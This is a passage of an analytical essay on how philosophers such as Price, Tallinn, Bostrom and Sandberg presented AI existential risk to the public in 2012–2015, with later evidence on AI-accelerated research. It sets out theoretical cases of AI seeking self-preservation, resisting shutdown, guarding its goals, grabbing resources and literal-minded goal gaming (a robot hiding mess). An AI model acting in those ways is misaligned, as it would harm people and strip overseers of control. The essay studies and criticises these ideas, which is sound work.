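# Philosophers' public essays, interviews and talks on AI risk, 2012–2015

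## The people, the outlets and the ideas they had to explain

Between 2012 and 2015, a few academic philosophers told newspaper and magazine readers and a conference audience that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might one day endanger humanity. The statistician I. J. Good had published the core of their argument in 1965. For most of the time since, it had circulated on internet forums and at small workshops, and universities had taken little interest in it. Huw Price at Cambridge and Nick Bostrom at Oxford did the most to bring it to the general public.

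The public record consists of pieces that academic philosophers wrote for general readers and pieces that journalists based on interviews with them. Most of it comes from eight episodes. Price wrote two essays, the first with the software engineer Jaan Tallinn. The University of Cambridge announced a new research centre, and newspapers responded with Terminator headlines. The journalist Ross Andersen interviewed Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) then set off a public dispute among philosophers. In 2015 the website Edge asked its contributors about thinking machines, Bostrom gave a TED talk, and The New Yorker ran a profile of him. This record excludes Bostrom's journal articles because few non-specialists read them, but the popular pieces took much of their argument from those articles.

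### The people and their institutes

Price's background was far from AI. His biography at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk lists books on truth and on the direction of time, and ten years as director of the Centre for Time in Sydney. He then moved to Cambridge as Bertrand Russell Professor of Philosophy. In his New York Times essay, *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) said he had no great expertise in AI and credited his interest to a meeting with Tallinn, a founder of the internet telephone service Skype. Tallinn is not a philosopher, but he is included here because he worried about AI before Price did and knew the software business firsthand.

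In 2012 the two of them joined the cosmologist Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, in proposing the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, to study dangers that come from human technology. The centre was still only a proposal when the press first covered it. In a November 2012 Associated Press report, *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans*, Hui (2012) wrote that the launch was planned for 2013.

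Oxford had a head start because Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) there in 2005, inside the Faculty of Philosophy and the Oxford Martin School. He was born in Sweden and trained in physics, computational neuroscience and logic as well as philosophy. Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist by training whom the press often called a philosopher, worked with him at FHI, and in 2008 they wrote a report on whether engineers could copy a human brain into software. AI was one of the many subjects FHI covered. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. In a closing statement quoted in 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*, it blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty, which had frozen the institute's fundraising and hiring from 2020.

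### The outlets

The Conversation, which published Price's first essay, is a website that began in Australia in 2011. Academics write about subjects they study, and journalists edit their articles. The Stone, where his second appeared, was the New York Times's online philosophy series. Aeon is an online magazine of long essays on ideas, founded in London in 2012. Edge is the website of the literary agent John Brockman, who for many years asked a long list of scientists and writers one question annually and posted their short answers. TED runs conferences where speakers get at most eighteen minutes, and it posts the recordings online for free.

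The outlets differed in who chose the words. Price in The Stone, the contributors to Edge and Bostrom at TED spoke for themselves, within the limits of length and editing. In Andersen's Aeon essay and the New Yorker profile, journalists chose which of Bostrom's remarks to print and what to set beside them. A university press office wrote the Cambridge announcement, and newspapers then rewrote it. A claim in a headline may therefore differ from the one published under the philosopher's own name.

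### What readers knew about AI in 2012

A general reader in 2012 knew AI from films and a handful of products. Hui's report mentioned HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, almost immediately. Real systems were much duller, and each did one job. *Artificial intelligence* (2012), Price and Tallinn's essay for The Conversation, listed the fields in which machines had already outdone people, including chess, trivia games, financial trading and the recognition of faces and handwriting. Nothing on the market resembled artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine able to achieve goals across as wide a range of situations as a human can. The field also had a record of broken promises, and periods of excitement had been followed by "AI winters" in which funding fell sharply.

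Price told Hui that AI risk "tends to be regarded as a flakey concern" and that he wanted to push the subject forward within "the respectable scientific community". More than a decade later, Price (2023) was still quoting newspaper articles that treated the danger as a thought experiment from the fringes of tech culture.

Price and Tallinn recommended the one respectable paper on the topic to their readers, *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010). David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher famous for his work on consciousness, had taken up the topic after an invitation to speak at a 2009 conference in New York. He complained that academics had largely ignored Good's idea, and guessed that its "highly speculative flavor" had put them off. He wanted to restate the argument as premises and a conclusion, so that an opponent would have to say which premise was false. By 2012 the *Journal of Consciousness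 Studies* had printed 26 contributions in response. "Singularity" is the popular name for what Good called an intelligence explosion, though some writers use it loosely for any technological change too fast to predict.

### The intelligence explosion

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Later writers usually say "superintelligence", meaning an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human performance in almost every field.

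Good himself was in favour of building an ultraintelligent machine. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that the survival of man depends on building one early. Good also called it the "last invention" people would ever have to make, on condition that the machine was docile and would explain how they could stay in control of it. Later quotations often drop this condition, although people who worry about an intelligence explosion are worried that it won't be met.

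The argument for an intelligence explosion can fail if each improvement is smaller than the last. If each generation of machines designs a successor 10% more capable than itself, then after 25 generations the machines are more than ten times as capable as the first. But if a 10% improvement leads to one of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, the machines never become more than about 21% more capable than the first, however long the process continues. Chalmers raised this pattern of diminishing returns himself and called it perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. He replied that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in what gets designed, and gave the gap between Alan Turing and an average person as an illustration. This is plausible, but it relies on intuition about a quantity that nobody had measured.

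The full version of Chalmers's argument has three premises: there will be human-level AI; soon afterwards there will be AI more intelligent than any human; and soon after that there will be AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. He qualified each premise with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to build others, such as a war or a decision not to proceed. He thought a decision not to proceed was the most likely thing to prevent an intelligence explosion. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at somewhat over one half.

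### Goals and intelligence

Bostrom argued that very intelligent machines would not necessarily be kind, so an intelligence explosion would not necessarily be good news. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the orthogonality thesis and gave its standard statement, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, where a position on one axis does not fix the position on the other. A route-planning program, for example, will find the fastest way to a hospital or to a bank that the driver means to rob, and a better program finds both routes faster. Bostrom himself imagined a superintelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate the decimals of pi.

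An obvious objection is that a mind clever enough to do all this would also see that counting sand is pointless, or that hurting people is wrong. One of Bostrom's several answers came from David Hume, who held that beliefs never move anybody to act without a desire. Bostrom did not want his argument to depend entirely on Hume, so he also narrowed "intelligence" to skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. Even if there are moral truths that any fully rational being would obey, a machine could be highly intelligent in this sense and lack whatever faculty grasps them.

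Bostrom's thesis is about which minds are possible, which makes it hard to refute but also limits what follows from it. He allowed a few exceptions (a very simple system could not hold very complex goals, for instance). The thesis does not cover how likely engineers are to build an indifferent superintelligence. On that question, Bostrom said only that simple goals like counting sand would be easier to build in than human values, and he gave no detailed argument for it. His FHI colleague Stuart Armstrong later defended a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*, which suggests that the original needed some strengthening.

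Why should anyone fear a machine that only wants to calculate pi? Bostrom's answer was instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would tend to seek the same means. He credited the underlying idea to the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, who had written about it in 2008, and he discussed five such means:

- staying in existence, because an agent that no longer exists cannot pursue its goal;
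- keeping the goal unchanged, because a future self with other goals would neglect the present one;
- becoming more intelligent;
- improving its technology;
- acquiring resources.

The pi machine can compute more digits with more computers, which need energy and matter, some of which people are using. People might also switch it off. It would therefore have a reason to get them out of the way even if it didn't hate them. A modest goal can also be unsafe. Bostrom considered a machine that is to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using resources to check the count, then to check the check, as long as each further test slightly raises its confidence and doesn't hinder its goal.

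The idea does not depend on machines having urges. Bostrom pointed out that most adults file tax returns, and nobody supposes they have a drive to do so. He added qualifications that are easy to lose in a short popular piece. Grabbing resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that has poor technology or faces rivals as strong as itself. Knowing that a superintelligence would seek resources is also not enough to predict how it would get them. The frightening cases mostly concern a single machine with no serious competitor, so readers can reasonably object to them if they doubt that one machine would ever get so far ahead.

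If intelligence does not bring good goals with it, somebody has to put them in. This raises the goal specification problem, the difficulty of stating a goal so that a system pursuing it literally also does what its makers meant. Suppose the owner of a household robot tells it to make sure that no mess is visible in the living room. The robot could satisfy this instruction by tidying up, sweeping everything into the wardrobe or locking the living-room door. People rarely notice how much they leave unsaid when they give orders to other people, because the listener fills it in. Bostrom touched on the problem only in a footnote to the 2012 paper, where he called it the "value-loading problem" and warned that even someone who knew how to build the intelligence might not find it easy to give the machine a goal that respects human beings.

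### Existential risk

The Cambridge centre's name includes the term "existential risk". In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2012) defined this as a risk that threatens either the early extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential. Extinction is one of the four ways he said this could happen. A civilisation that collapsed and never recovered would also count, even if millions of people survived.

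Price used "existential risk" more narrowly than Bostrom. In his New York Times essay, he reserved it for catastrophic risks to the species that are "our fault" because they arise from human technologies. An asteroid big enough to wipe out humanity would therefore count under Bostrom's definition but not under Price's. Both men still thought that natural disasters make up a small part of the danger, and AI qualifies under either definition.

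Both also used a precaution argument, which holds that even an unlikely risk deserves attention if the possible loss is very large. Bostrom illustrated it with a cave. If a traveller cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives inside, the cave is unsafe for that traveller, even if it turns out to be empty. He also made the argument with arithmetic. If a billion people could live on Earth at a time for another billion years, there is room for at least 10^16 future lives of normal length. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) would then be worth a hundred million lives in expectation.

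Multiplying a tiny probability by an astronomical number can justify nearly anything, and Bostrom conceded in a footnote that extremely small chances raise problems that moral theory has not solved. But he did not think the chances were that small. He cited an informal poll, mostly of academics who study global catastrophes, in which the median estimate was a 19% chance of human extinction from all causes by 2100. He warned that the respondents might not represent experts in general.

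## The Conversation, August 2012: AI as a suspicious package

Price and Tallinn wrote their essay in The Conversation for people who had never heard of Good or Bostrom. They began with a practice familiar to airline passengers, in which police send a robot to a suspicious package so that no officer has to stand next to it. They then asked what anyone should do if the robots are the risk. CSER's *AI — Can we keep it in the box?* (2012), the centre's own copy of the opening, is dated 5 August 2012, a few months before newspapers began covering the centre.

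The package is a good image because nobody thinks bomb squads are silly, even though nearly every abandoned bag is harmless. But it fits AI loosely. Police have dealt with thousands of bags and know roughly how many are bombs, while nobody has ever seen a superintelligence. A bag also sits still while people decide what to do, and little is lost by destroying one. Price and Tallinn pointed out another difference, that people are still deciding what goes into the AI package. Their title asks whether AI can stay "in the box", a phrase that writers on AI risk use for sealing a system off from the outside world, but they never discussed whether that would work.

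### Birds, brains and the human bar

Price and Tallinn argued that AI's long record of broken promises didn't show that machines would never match people. People could once have said the same about heavier-than-air flight, they replied to sceptics, and some doubters refused to believe the reports about the Wright brothers. Nature had already produced flight in birds and thought in brains, so a sceptic needs some reason other than past failures to think engineers can't do the same.

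The example of the brain is a good reply to anyone who says AI will "never" reach human level, but it doesn't show how soon it might. People in 1500 could see from birds that flight was possible, but not that powered flight was four centuries away. Nature also has no example of a mind far above the human level, so the step from human-level AI to superintelligence needs a separate argument.

Price and Tallinn described a graph to suggest that computers were getting closer to human ability. A rising curve stands for progress in computing, which included Moore's law and the steady advance of "narrow" AI programs that each do one task. Under Moore's law, the computing power that fits on a chip doubles every two years. A horizontal bar stands for human ability. They wrote that a steep curve and a flat line "seem destined to intersect".

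The curve could flatten below the bar, as in Chalmers's pattern of diminishing returns. But if the doubling continues, the size of the gap has surprisingly little effect on the date. Doubling every two years closes a thousandfold gap in about 20 years, a millionfold gap in 40 and a billionfold gap in 60, so misjudging the gap by a factor of a thousand shifts the date by only about 20 years. This helps Price and Tallinn's argument, because they admitted later in the essay that they did not know how big the gap was.

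They said they didn't know because nobody knew exactly what makes human thought different from the machine learning of the time. That reason is a bigger problem than their not knowing, because it means the curve and the bar may not belong on the same graph. The curve measures computing power, while the bar measures the ability to think. A faster chip makes a chess program play better chess but brings it no closer to holding a conversation. If what's missing is an idea, counting transistors won't predict when someone will have it.

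Listing the victories of narrow AI doesn't fix this, because a list doesn't give a quantity. The list was also generous in counting driving among the things at which machines had already beaten people. Price and Tallinn suggested that robot drivers might completely rewire the economy in "the next decade or so", but this had not happened by 2022.

Price and Tallinn gave only one date for human-level machines, and it was better supported. They cited Sandberg and Bostrom's report on copying a human brain into software, which suggested that this might be possible around the middle of the century. Copying a brain doesn't require a theory of thought, so scanning technology and computing power are the right things to measure, provided that the scan captures whatever matters in the brain.

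### When software writes software

A computer that beats grandmasters at chess does little harm, but Price and Tallinn worried about machines taking over the work that controls the speed of technological progress, and above all about machines that write programs. Once computers program better than people, they argued, progress will run at "the speed of silicon" rather than the speed of human thought and conversation. They combined Good's intelligence explosion with the "technological singularity" of Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. Vinge answered "Yes, but only briefly" when asked whether computers would ever be as smart as people.

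A machine could therefore be very bad at nursing, diplomacy and humor and still set off an intelligence explosion, as long as it was good enough at the few skills needed to make better machines. Readers in 2012 could not check any of this, but by the end of 2026 there was some evidence, mostly from one company.

That company is Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cites the company's claim that Claude had written 80% of the code merged into the company's own software. Both figures come from the company, and both measure the amount of code, which a programmer can double without achieving anything.

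METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tried to measure progress instead. It spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff before publishing *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* that Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it.

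Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists METR's many warnings about these numbers. The true speed-up could be from 1.3 to 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so its figure may be too high. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the following year look fast. But the figure could be too low if automating more of the research speeds up progress further.

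The report is hard for anyone else to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Salvaggio noted that METR has close ties to the industry and that the report came out shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market debut. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* explains that METR does not accept payment for its work, though the companies give it access and free use of their models. The report is still much better evidence than a company's statement about itself, but readers have to take a good deal of it on trust.

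If the figures are about right, code output went up eightfold while progress only doubled. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them around 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, but a twofold speed-up would not be surprising even if the employees were right. If programming is half of the work of building a model and becomes 12 times faster, while the other half doesn't speed up, the whole job goes only about 1.8 times faster. The other half might be waiting for experiments to finish or deciding which ones to run. Price and Tallinn wrote of "the moment" when computers overtake human programmers, but there needn't be any such moment if other parts of the job hold up progress.

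An intelligence explosion also requires self-sustaining acceleration, not just a one-time speed-up. If Anthropic now made what used to be a year's progress every six months and stayed at that pace, it would make ten years' worth in five. If each step also halved the time needed for the next, the steps would take six months, then three, then one and a half, and an unlimited number of them would fit into a single year.

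Nobody has yet shown that the second pattern is happening. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) found no sustained self-improvement from 2023 to 2025, although he wrote before most of the acceleration that METR measured. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. People at Anthropic were mostly using the models as assistants. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that test scores began rising about twice as fast around October 2025. Either pattern would produce a faster rise at first.

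Some people close to the subject are nevertheless alarmed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that Anthropic had crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. If the acceleration compounds, she wrote, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the report. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), her colleagues judged that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but that those models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold.

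The 2012 essay was right to focus on machines writing the software behind better machines. They have since started to do so, and progress at one leading company seems to have sped up as a result. Whether the process can reinforce itself is as uncertain as it was when Good wrote.

### Indifference and the gorillas

Price and Tallinn worried that an intelligent machine might be indifferent to people, rather than hate them as films had taught people to imagine. Hostility, they wrote, is an animal emotion, and there is probably no reason to expect it in a computer. But love, happiness and even survival matter to people because of a particular evolutionary history, which computer programs do not share. An intelligent machine might therefore care about people only as much as people care about "the bugs on the windscreen".

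They also mentioned the complaint that corporations behave like psychopaths when nobody reins them in, and suggested that an AI could be similar but much cleverer and faster. They pointed doubters to gorillas, which are dying out mainly because humans control the environment and change it in ways that hurt them, mostly without wishing them any harm.

The gorilla comparison makes Bostrom's instrumental convergence easy to grasp without technical terms. Its weak point is that gorillas had no say in what humans came to want, while AI developers choose what to build and can test it before they release it. Some later systems have also learned from large amounts of human writing, which gives them at least some exposure to human values, though a system that can describe kindness won't necessarily be kind. The comparison shows that a more intelligent species can ruin one it doesn't care about, but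 not that an AI would turn out indifferent when its makers are trying to make it care.

### What "the pessimists" are for

Price and Tallinn rarely presented the frightening claims as their own. They attributed to unnamed "pessimists" the claims that some domains matter more than others and that Good's last invention is unlikely to be good news, as well as the point about gorillas. The labels are also slightly reversed, because their "optimist" takes comfort in AI's failures and their "pessimist" expects AI to succeed.

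This device let two people who were founding a research centre report an odd-sounding view without staking their reputations on it, at a time when Price knew that other academics found the subject flaky. It also lets a sceptical reader follow the story to the end without agreeing to anything. The drawback is that nobody can tell which claims the two writers would defend. They sometimes forgot the device and wrote in their own voice, as when they said that there seems to be no reason to expect machines to share human values. Most of the argument depends on that claim.

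The device also suits the precaution argument, which requires only that the pessimists might be right. Price and Tallinn granted that they might be wrong, but replied that police investigate suspicious packages even though very few are bombs.

A precaution that removes a risk is worthwhile if the probability of disaster, multiplied by the size of the loss, is greater than what people give up to take the precaution. Suppose a disaster would kill everyone alive, and the average person would otherwise live for another 40 years, or about 350,000 hours. A precaution that takes one hour of each person's life is then worthwhile if the chance of disaster is above one in 350,000, while one that takes a full year is worthwhile only if the chance is above one in 40. Counting future generations would lower both thresholds a great deal. But the size of the loss never settles the question alone, since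 the answer also depends on how much people give up and whether the precaution works.

Price and Tallinn wanted people to stop treating intelligent machines as "the stuff of science fiction" and to begin serious research on making them safe. They did not ask anyone to stop building AI. Hundreds of developers were still assembling it piece by piece, so there was time to influence the result, and they thought their readers owed the effort to their grandchildren and their ancestors. The call for research is the best-supported part of the essay, because a few researchers' salaries are a small price even if the risk is tiny. The essay ended with a note that the two were setting up a centre to do this kind of research.

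### "Big bang, low bar"

Price returned to the precaution argument eleven years later, when the journal Nature told people in an editorial to stop talking about an AI doomsday. He and Matthew Connelly, by then the director of CSER, replied directly in *Nature and the Machines* (Price and Connelly 2023). Price reworked the piece on his own as *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024). The title is his proposed slogan for the rule that a bigger potential disaster deserves attention at a lower probability, and he wanted it to be as handy as "correlation is not causation."

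Price drew some support from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who has written about the consequences of different mistakes. Emergency rooms test many healthy people with chest pain to avoid sending home someone who is having a heart attack. Criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In each case, the burden of proof depends on which mistake would be worse. Price argued that wrongly dismissing the danger of AI would be by far the worse mistake, so people who want to dismiss it need an extremely strong case.

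Price used aviation to estimate an acceptable level of risk from AI that threatens the species. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day, so three serious accidents a year would be roughly one for every ten million flights. He offered this rate as a "very crude upper bound". By contrast, he noted, NASA's managers had aimed for a one in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while the engineers whom Richard Feynman surveyed after the 1986 Challenger disaster estimated the risk at about one in 100.

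It isn't clear what would count as a flight for AI, though. The airline figure is a risk per trip, and there are more than 36 million trips a year. For AI, a trip might be the whole of humanity's experience with the technology, the release of each new model, or a single year, and these set very different standards. Price was right to call the figure an upper bound, since a plane crash kills a few hundred people at most. A one in ten million chance of killing eight billion people still amounts to 800 expected deaths.

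Price also considered where such probabilities could come from without trial data on global catastrophes. He answered that the Challenger engineers had no large trials either, and that risk managers always work with rough and disputed expert estimates because doing nothing is also a choice. This answer is fair but limited, since the engineers had designed the part that failed. Price himself listed this as a difference between the two cases.

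A tougher objection is the problem of tiny probabilities, which Bostrom had left open and philosophers call Pascal's mugging. An unarmed mugger promises his victim an astronomically large reward tomorrow in exchange for his wallet today, and the arithmetic seems to favour handing it over. Similarly, a low enough bar might forbid almost anything if somebody describes a big enough disaster. Price called this a reasonable point, but replied that people have to rely on the expertise of those raising the alarm, and that the probabilities people claim for AI are "very far from tiny".

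The reply avoids the Pascal's mugging objection, but it changes the argument. In 2012 Price and Tallinn said that caution made sense even if the risk was very small. By 2024 Price was defending caution partly by saying that experts don't think the risk is small. The objection returns if those experts are wrong, and if they are right, hardly anyone needs a special principle about small risks to take notice. Price's evidence for the probabilities was a 2021 survey posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website popular with people who already worry about AI, so its estimates may well skew high.

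### Whether the talk itself does harm

Nature's editors objected instead to the effects of talking about an AI doomsday. They wrote that visions of an all-powerful machine encourage nations to race for it, attract investment and weaken the case for regulating AI companies. They added that such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion and leaves other communities out. The AI Now Institute, a New York group that studies AI's social consequences and whose director the editors quoted, posted the main passage under the title *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*.

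The Conversation, which had published Price and Tallinn, also ran an opposing article. *Let's focus on AI's tangible risks* treats superintelligence as even more speculative than AGI and points to the automated decision systems that already affect social media and the labour market.

Price and Connelly found it absurd to think that people can't worry about two things at once. They also thought the two kinds of risk were connected, since a mental health crisis made worse by addictive software would leave society less able to cope with any other threat. Price later conceded that time and money are limited, but took this as a reason for researchers on both kinds of risk to work together. He also quoted the argument that decisions made now can restrict later choices.

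This answers the complaint about attention reasonably well, but not the complaint about racing. If talk of superintelligence makes governments and investors hurry to build it, the talk increases the danger, and worrying about two things at once doesn't help. Price treated the passage about racing as an attack on scientists' motives, but it was mainly a claim about consequences. His own principle ought to apply to it, because a small chance that public warnings will speed up a dangerous race is also a small chance of a very big bang. He gave no estimate of that chance.

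### Sandberg's five threats

In May 2014, Anders Sandberg wrote *The five biggest threats to human existence* for The Conversation (Sandberg, 2014). He chose nuclear war, engineered pandemics, superintelligence, nanotechnology and "unknown unknowns". The Future of Humanity Institute noted that Business Insider and io9 had republished the article.

Sandberg put numbers on the risks where he could. If something like the Cuban missile crisis happens once every 69 years, and one in three such crises ends in nuclear war, the chance of war is about one in 200 per year. He thought it was unlikely to be much below one in 1,000. He added that even a full-scale war would probably not end humanity unless soot in the atmosphere ruined farming for years. For comparison, the average mammal species lasts about a million years, which gives a natural extinction risk of around one in a million per year. He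 made the same point to members of the public in an online session that month, and The Conversation published highlights as *From human extinction to super intelligence, two futurists explain*.

Sandberg gave no number for superintelligence. He repeated Bostrom's worries about badly chosen goals and added that software might improve quickly, because it can run on faster computers, spread across many of them and test different versions of itself. He mentioned "the people telling it what to do" as well as the machine, so he also counted people with a powerful tool as part of the danger.

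He then hedged far more openly than Price and Tallinn had. He wrote that nobody knows whether a rapid intelligence explosion is possible, and that perhaps civilisation as a whole is already improving itself as fast as it can. He added that nobody knows how dangerous the different forms of superintelligence would be or which countermeasures would work. Of his five threats, he thought superintelligence was the most likely to be either "massive or just a mirage".

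Sandberg added a condition missing from Price's slogan, that a risk is worth worrying about only if people can do something about it. He gave gamma ray bursts from exploding galaxies as an example of a risk that is possible and terrible but beyond anyone's control. A danger's priority changes when people learn how to act on it, as they did with plague through sanitation and vaccines. Superintelligence had an uncertain place on his list because he didn't know what would help. He thought the subject surprisingly under-researched, and recalled that even in the 1950s and 60s, when people were sure that superintelligence would arrive within a generation, they had hardly looked into safety.

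## The Cambridge centre's announcement, November 2012, and the Terminator headlines

Less than four months after Price and Tallinn published their essay, journalists around the world began reporting on the pair's planned research centre. Their source was a University of Cambridge press release of 25 November, *Humanity's last invention and our uncertain future* (2012). Within about two days, Google News listed 119 sources for the story, according to *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge makes headlines* (2012), a thread on the internet forum LessWrong, which is popular with people who worry about AI. Many of the articles carried a picture of the Terminator, the killer robot from the 1984 film.

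### What the university published

The press office began with I. J. Good, whom it introduced as a wartime codebreaker, a friend of Alan Turing and later an adviser to Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*. A science-fiction film was therefore part of the story before any journalist covered it. The office quoted Good's phrase "last invention" and his view that human survival depended on building such a machine. It left out his condition that the machine be docile, which makes Good look like an optimist whom the new centre is correcting. Nicholas Carr, who writes about technology, restored the condition in *The last invention*, a satirical post on his blog, Rough Type.

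Price's remarks in the release were dramatic but hedged. He said that "this century or next" humanity may well face a great shift, "when intelligence escapes the constraints of biology", an idea he returned to in the New York Times the following January. He also spoke of a possible "Pandora's box" moment with AGI that could be disastrous if people missed it. He added that nobody could predict this with certainty, which was why the risks needed study. Pandora could not put the evils back in her box, so the image suggests a single moment after which it is too late, but the release contains no argument that AI would arrive in that way.

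In the text between the quotations, the University of Cambridge writer hedged less than the people quoted, writing that technology advances "for the most part unchecked and unabated" and may be "the very thing that will end us". *Hasta la vista humanity* (2012), a sceptical feature from December, attributed the warning about technology advancing "unchecked" to the researchers themselves.

Price expected people to laugh and granted that his ideas could sound like science fiction, but he argued that any real risk becomes more dangerous if serious researchers avoid it for "sociological reasons". He hoped that Cambridge's reputation would make the subject more respectable.

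### From "the concerns" to a "robot uprising"

The Associated Press (AP) published Hui's report the same day. In it, Price said that nobody knows how serious the risks are or when they might arrive, so "dismissing the concerns is dangerous". Someone who thinks AI will probably turn out to be harmless could agree with him, because he was arguing that people shouldn't rule out a risk when they can't tell how big it is.

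By 26 November, BBC News' *Risk of robot uprising wiping out human race to be studied* had changed the sentence. It reported that the scientists said it would be "dangerous" to dismiss concerns of a potential robot uprising, quoting only the word "dangerous". It attributed one philosopher's statement to several scientists, omitted his reasons, and turned his unspecified "concerns" into concerns about a robot uprising. The word "robot" appears in neither the release nor Hui's text.

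The BBC put a picture of a Terminator at the top of the article, with a caption explaining that in the film the machines start to turn on the humans. To its credit, it called the films far-fetched, and near the end it quoted Price's warning about "machines that are not malicious, but machines whose interests don't include us". Rebels rise up because they resent their masters, so the uprising in the headline is a different danger from the one Price described. The BBC listed the threats that the centre would study as biotechnology, artificial life, nanotechnology and climate change, leaving out AI even though it was in the headline.

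Other sites copied the BBC and made their own changes. SiliconANGLE's *Center For Study Of Existential Risk To Assess "Terminator" Threat* (2012), published a day later, attributed to Price himself a warning against dismissing a robot uprising. The BBC's reporter had introduced the "not malicious" quotation with a clause about robots and computers becoming smarter than humans. SiliconANGLE moved that clause inside the quotation marks, so Price appeared to have talked about robots. *I, Revolution* (2012), an item from the website Current.com, credited the BBC and called the uprising a "robot apocalypse". Even a robotics site repeated the BBC's sentence uncorrected, under a Terminator picture, in Waibel's *Robot uprising risk to be studied* (2012).

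The BBC was only partly responsible for the *Terminator* comparisons, because some journalists thought of the film independently. Satherley's *Is artificial intelligence a threat to humanity?* (2012), dated 25 November, opened with the plot of *The Terminator*. Millennium Post's *Cambridge University set to open centre for 'terminator studies'* (2012) drew on a Daily Mail article rather than the BBC.

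All of this was avoidable. In *Will machines kill mankind?*, a short article for the Independent, Legge (2012) printed Price's sentence about dismissing the concerns along with his reasons for it. Legge also mentioned films, but he chose HAL and *I, Robot* and put them in the middle of the article.

### Who had interviewed Price?

The BBC wrote that Price had spoken to the AFP news agency, but every quotation from him in its article also appears, almost word for word, in Hui's report for AP. StrategicRISK, a trade magazine, wrote in *Cambridge University to open new centre to study threat* that Price "told the AP". SiliconANGLE credited AFP, but it was following the BBC, so it is not independent evidence.

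The BBC probably confused two agencies with similar initials. Price could have spoken to both, but people rarely repeat several sentences word for word, and no AFP report containing them is known. The Philippine Inquirer's website ran Hui's text beside a photograph of a German robot, credited as an "AFP FILE PHOTO". A page like that could easily cause the mistake, though there is no evidence that anyone at the BBC saw it.

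Other articles also misattributed quotations. Complex's *New Cambridge Research Center Aims to Save Us From Robopocalypse* (2012) presented Price's remarks about Pandora's box as an interview with The Register, a British technology site, when they came from the university's release. Grist, an American environmental magazine, credited the Guardian with quotations that were in Hui's report. Readers of these articles might have thought that Price was giving many interviews. Much of the coverage reused two texts, the release and the AP report, so the 119 sources contained far fewer than 119 independent accounts of what he believed.

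### Cancer, heart disease and robots

In the release, Price recalled a remark by Tallinn that had impressed him. Tallinn had said that "in his pessimistic moments" an AI accident seemed a likelier cause of his own death than either heart disease or cancer.

Tallinn was describing a mood. Taken as an estimate, his remark would imply an enormous risk, because heart disease and cancer each caused more than a fifth of deaths in the United States in 2012. Someone who puts the risk at 30% on one day in ten and at 2% on the other nine has an average estimate of 4.8%, which is still alarming but much smaller. Tallinn was also talking about himself, a man of about 40. The odds would be lower for a reader of 80, who is likely to die of something else before anyone builds an AGI.

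The Register's reporter kept some of Tallinn's qualification, writing that he "sometimes feels" this way. The headline, however, included the words "You're more likely to die from robots than cancer" in quotation marks, although neither Price nor Tallinn had said them. It presented Tallinn's feeling about himself as a fact about the reader and replaced the accident with robots. The Wooster's post on the gaming site The Escapist, *What Will Kill You First, Cancer or Robots?*, has a similar mismatch. The answer in the headline is "Probably Robots", while the text keeps "sometimes".

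Price's own accounts varied too. In his New York Times essay of January 2013, he wrote that Tallinn thought his chance of dying in an AI accident was "as high as" that of heart disease or cancer. This comparison is weaker because it makes the risks equal. But Price no longer mentioned that Tallinn was describing his pessimistic moments, and so presented a passing mood as a settled opinion. By June 2013 a Slashdot user, nk497, was asking in *The Men Trying To Save Us From the Machines* whether people were more likely to die from cancer or "be wiped out by a malevolent computer", which brought back the malice that Price had tried to rule out.

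### What reached the reader

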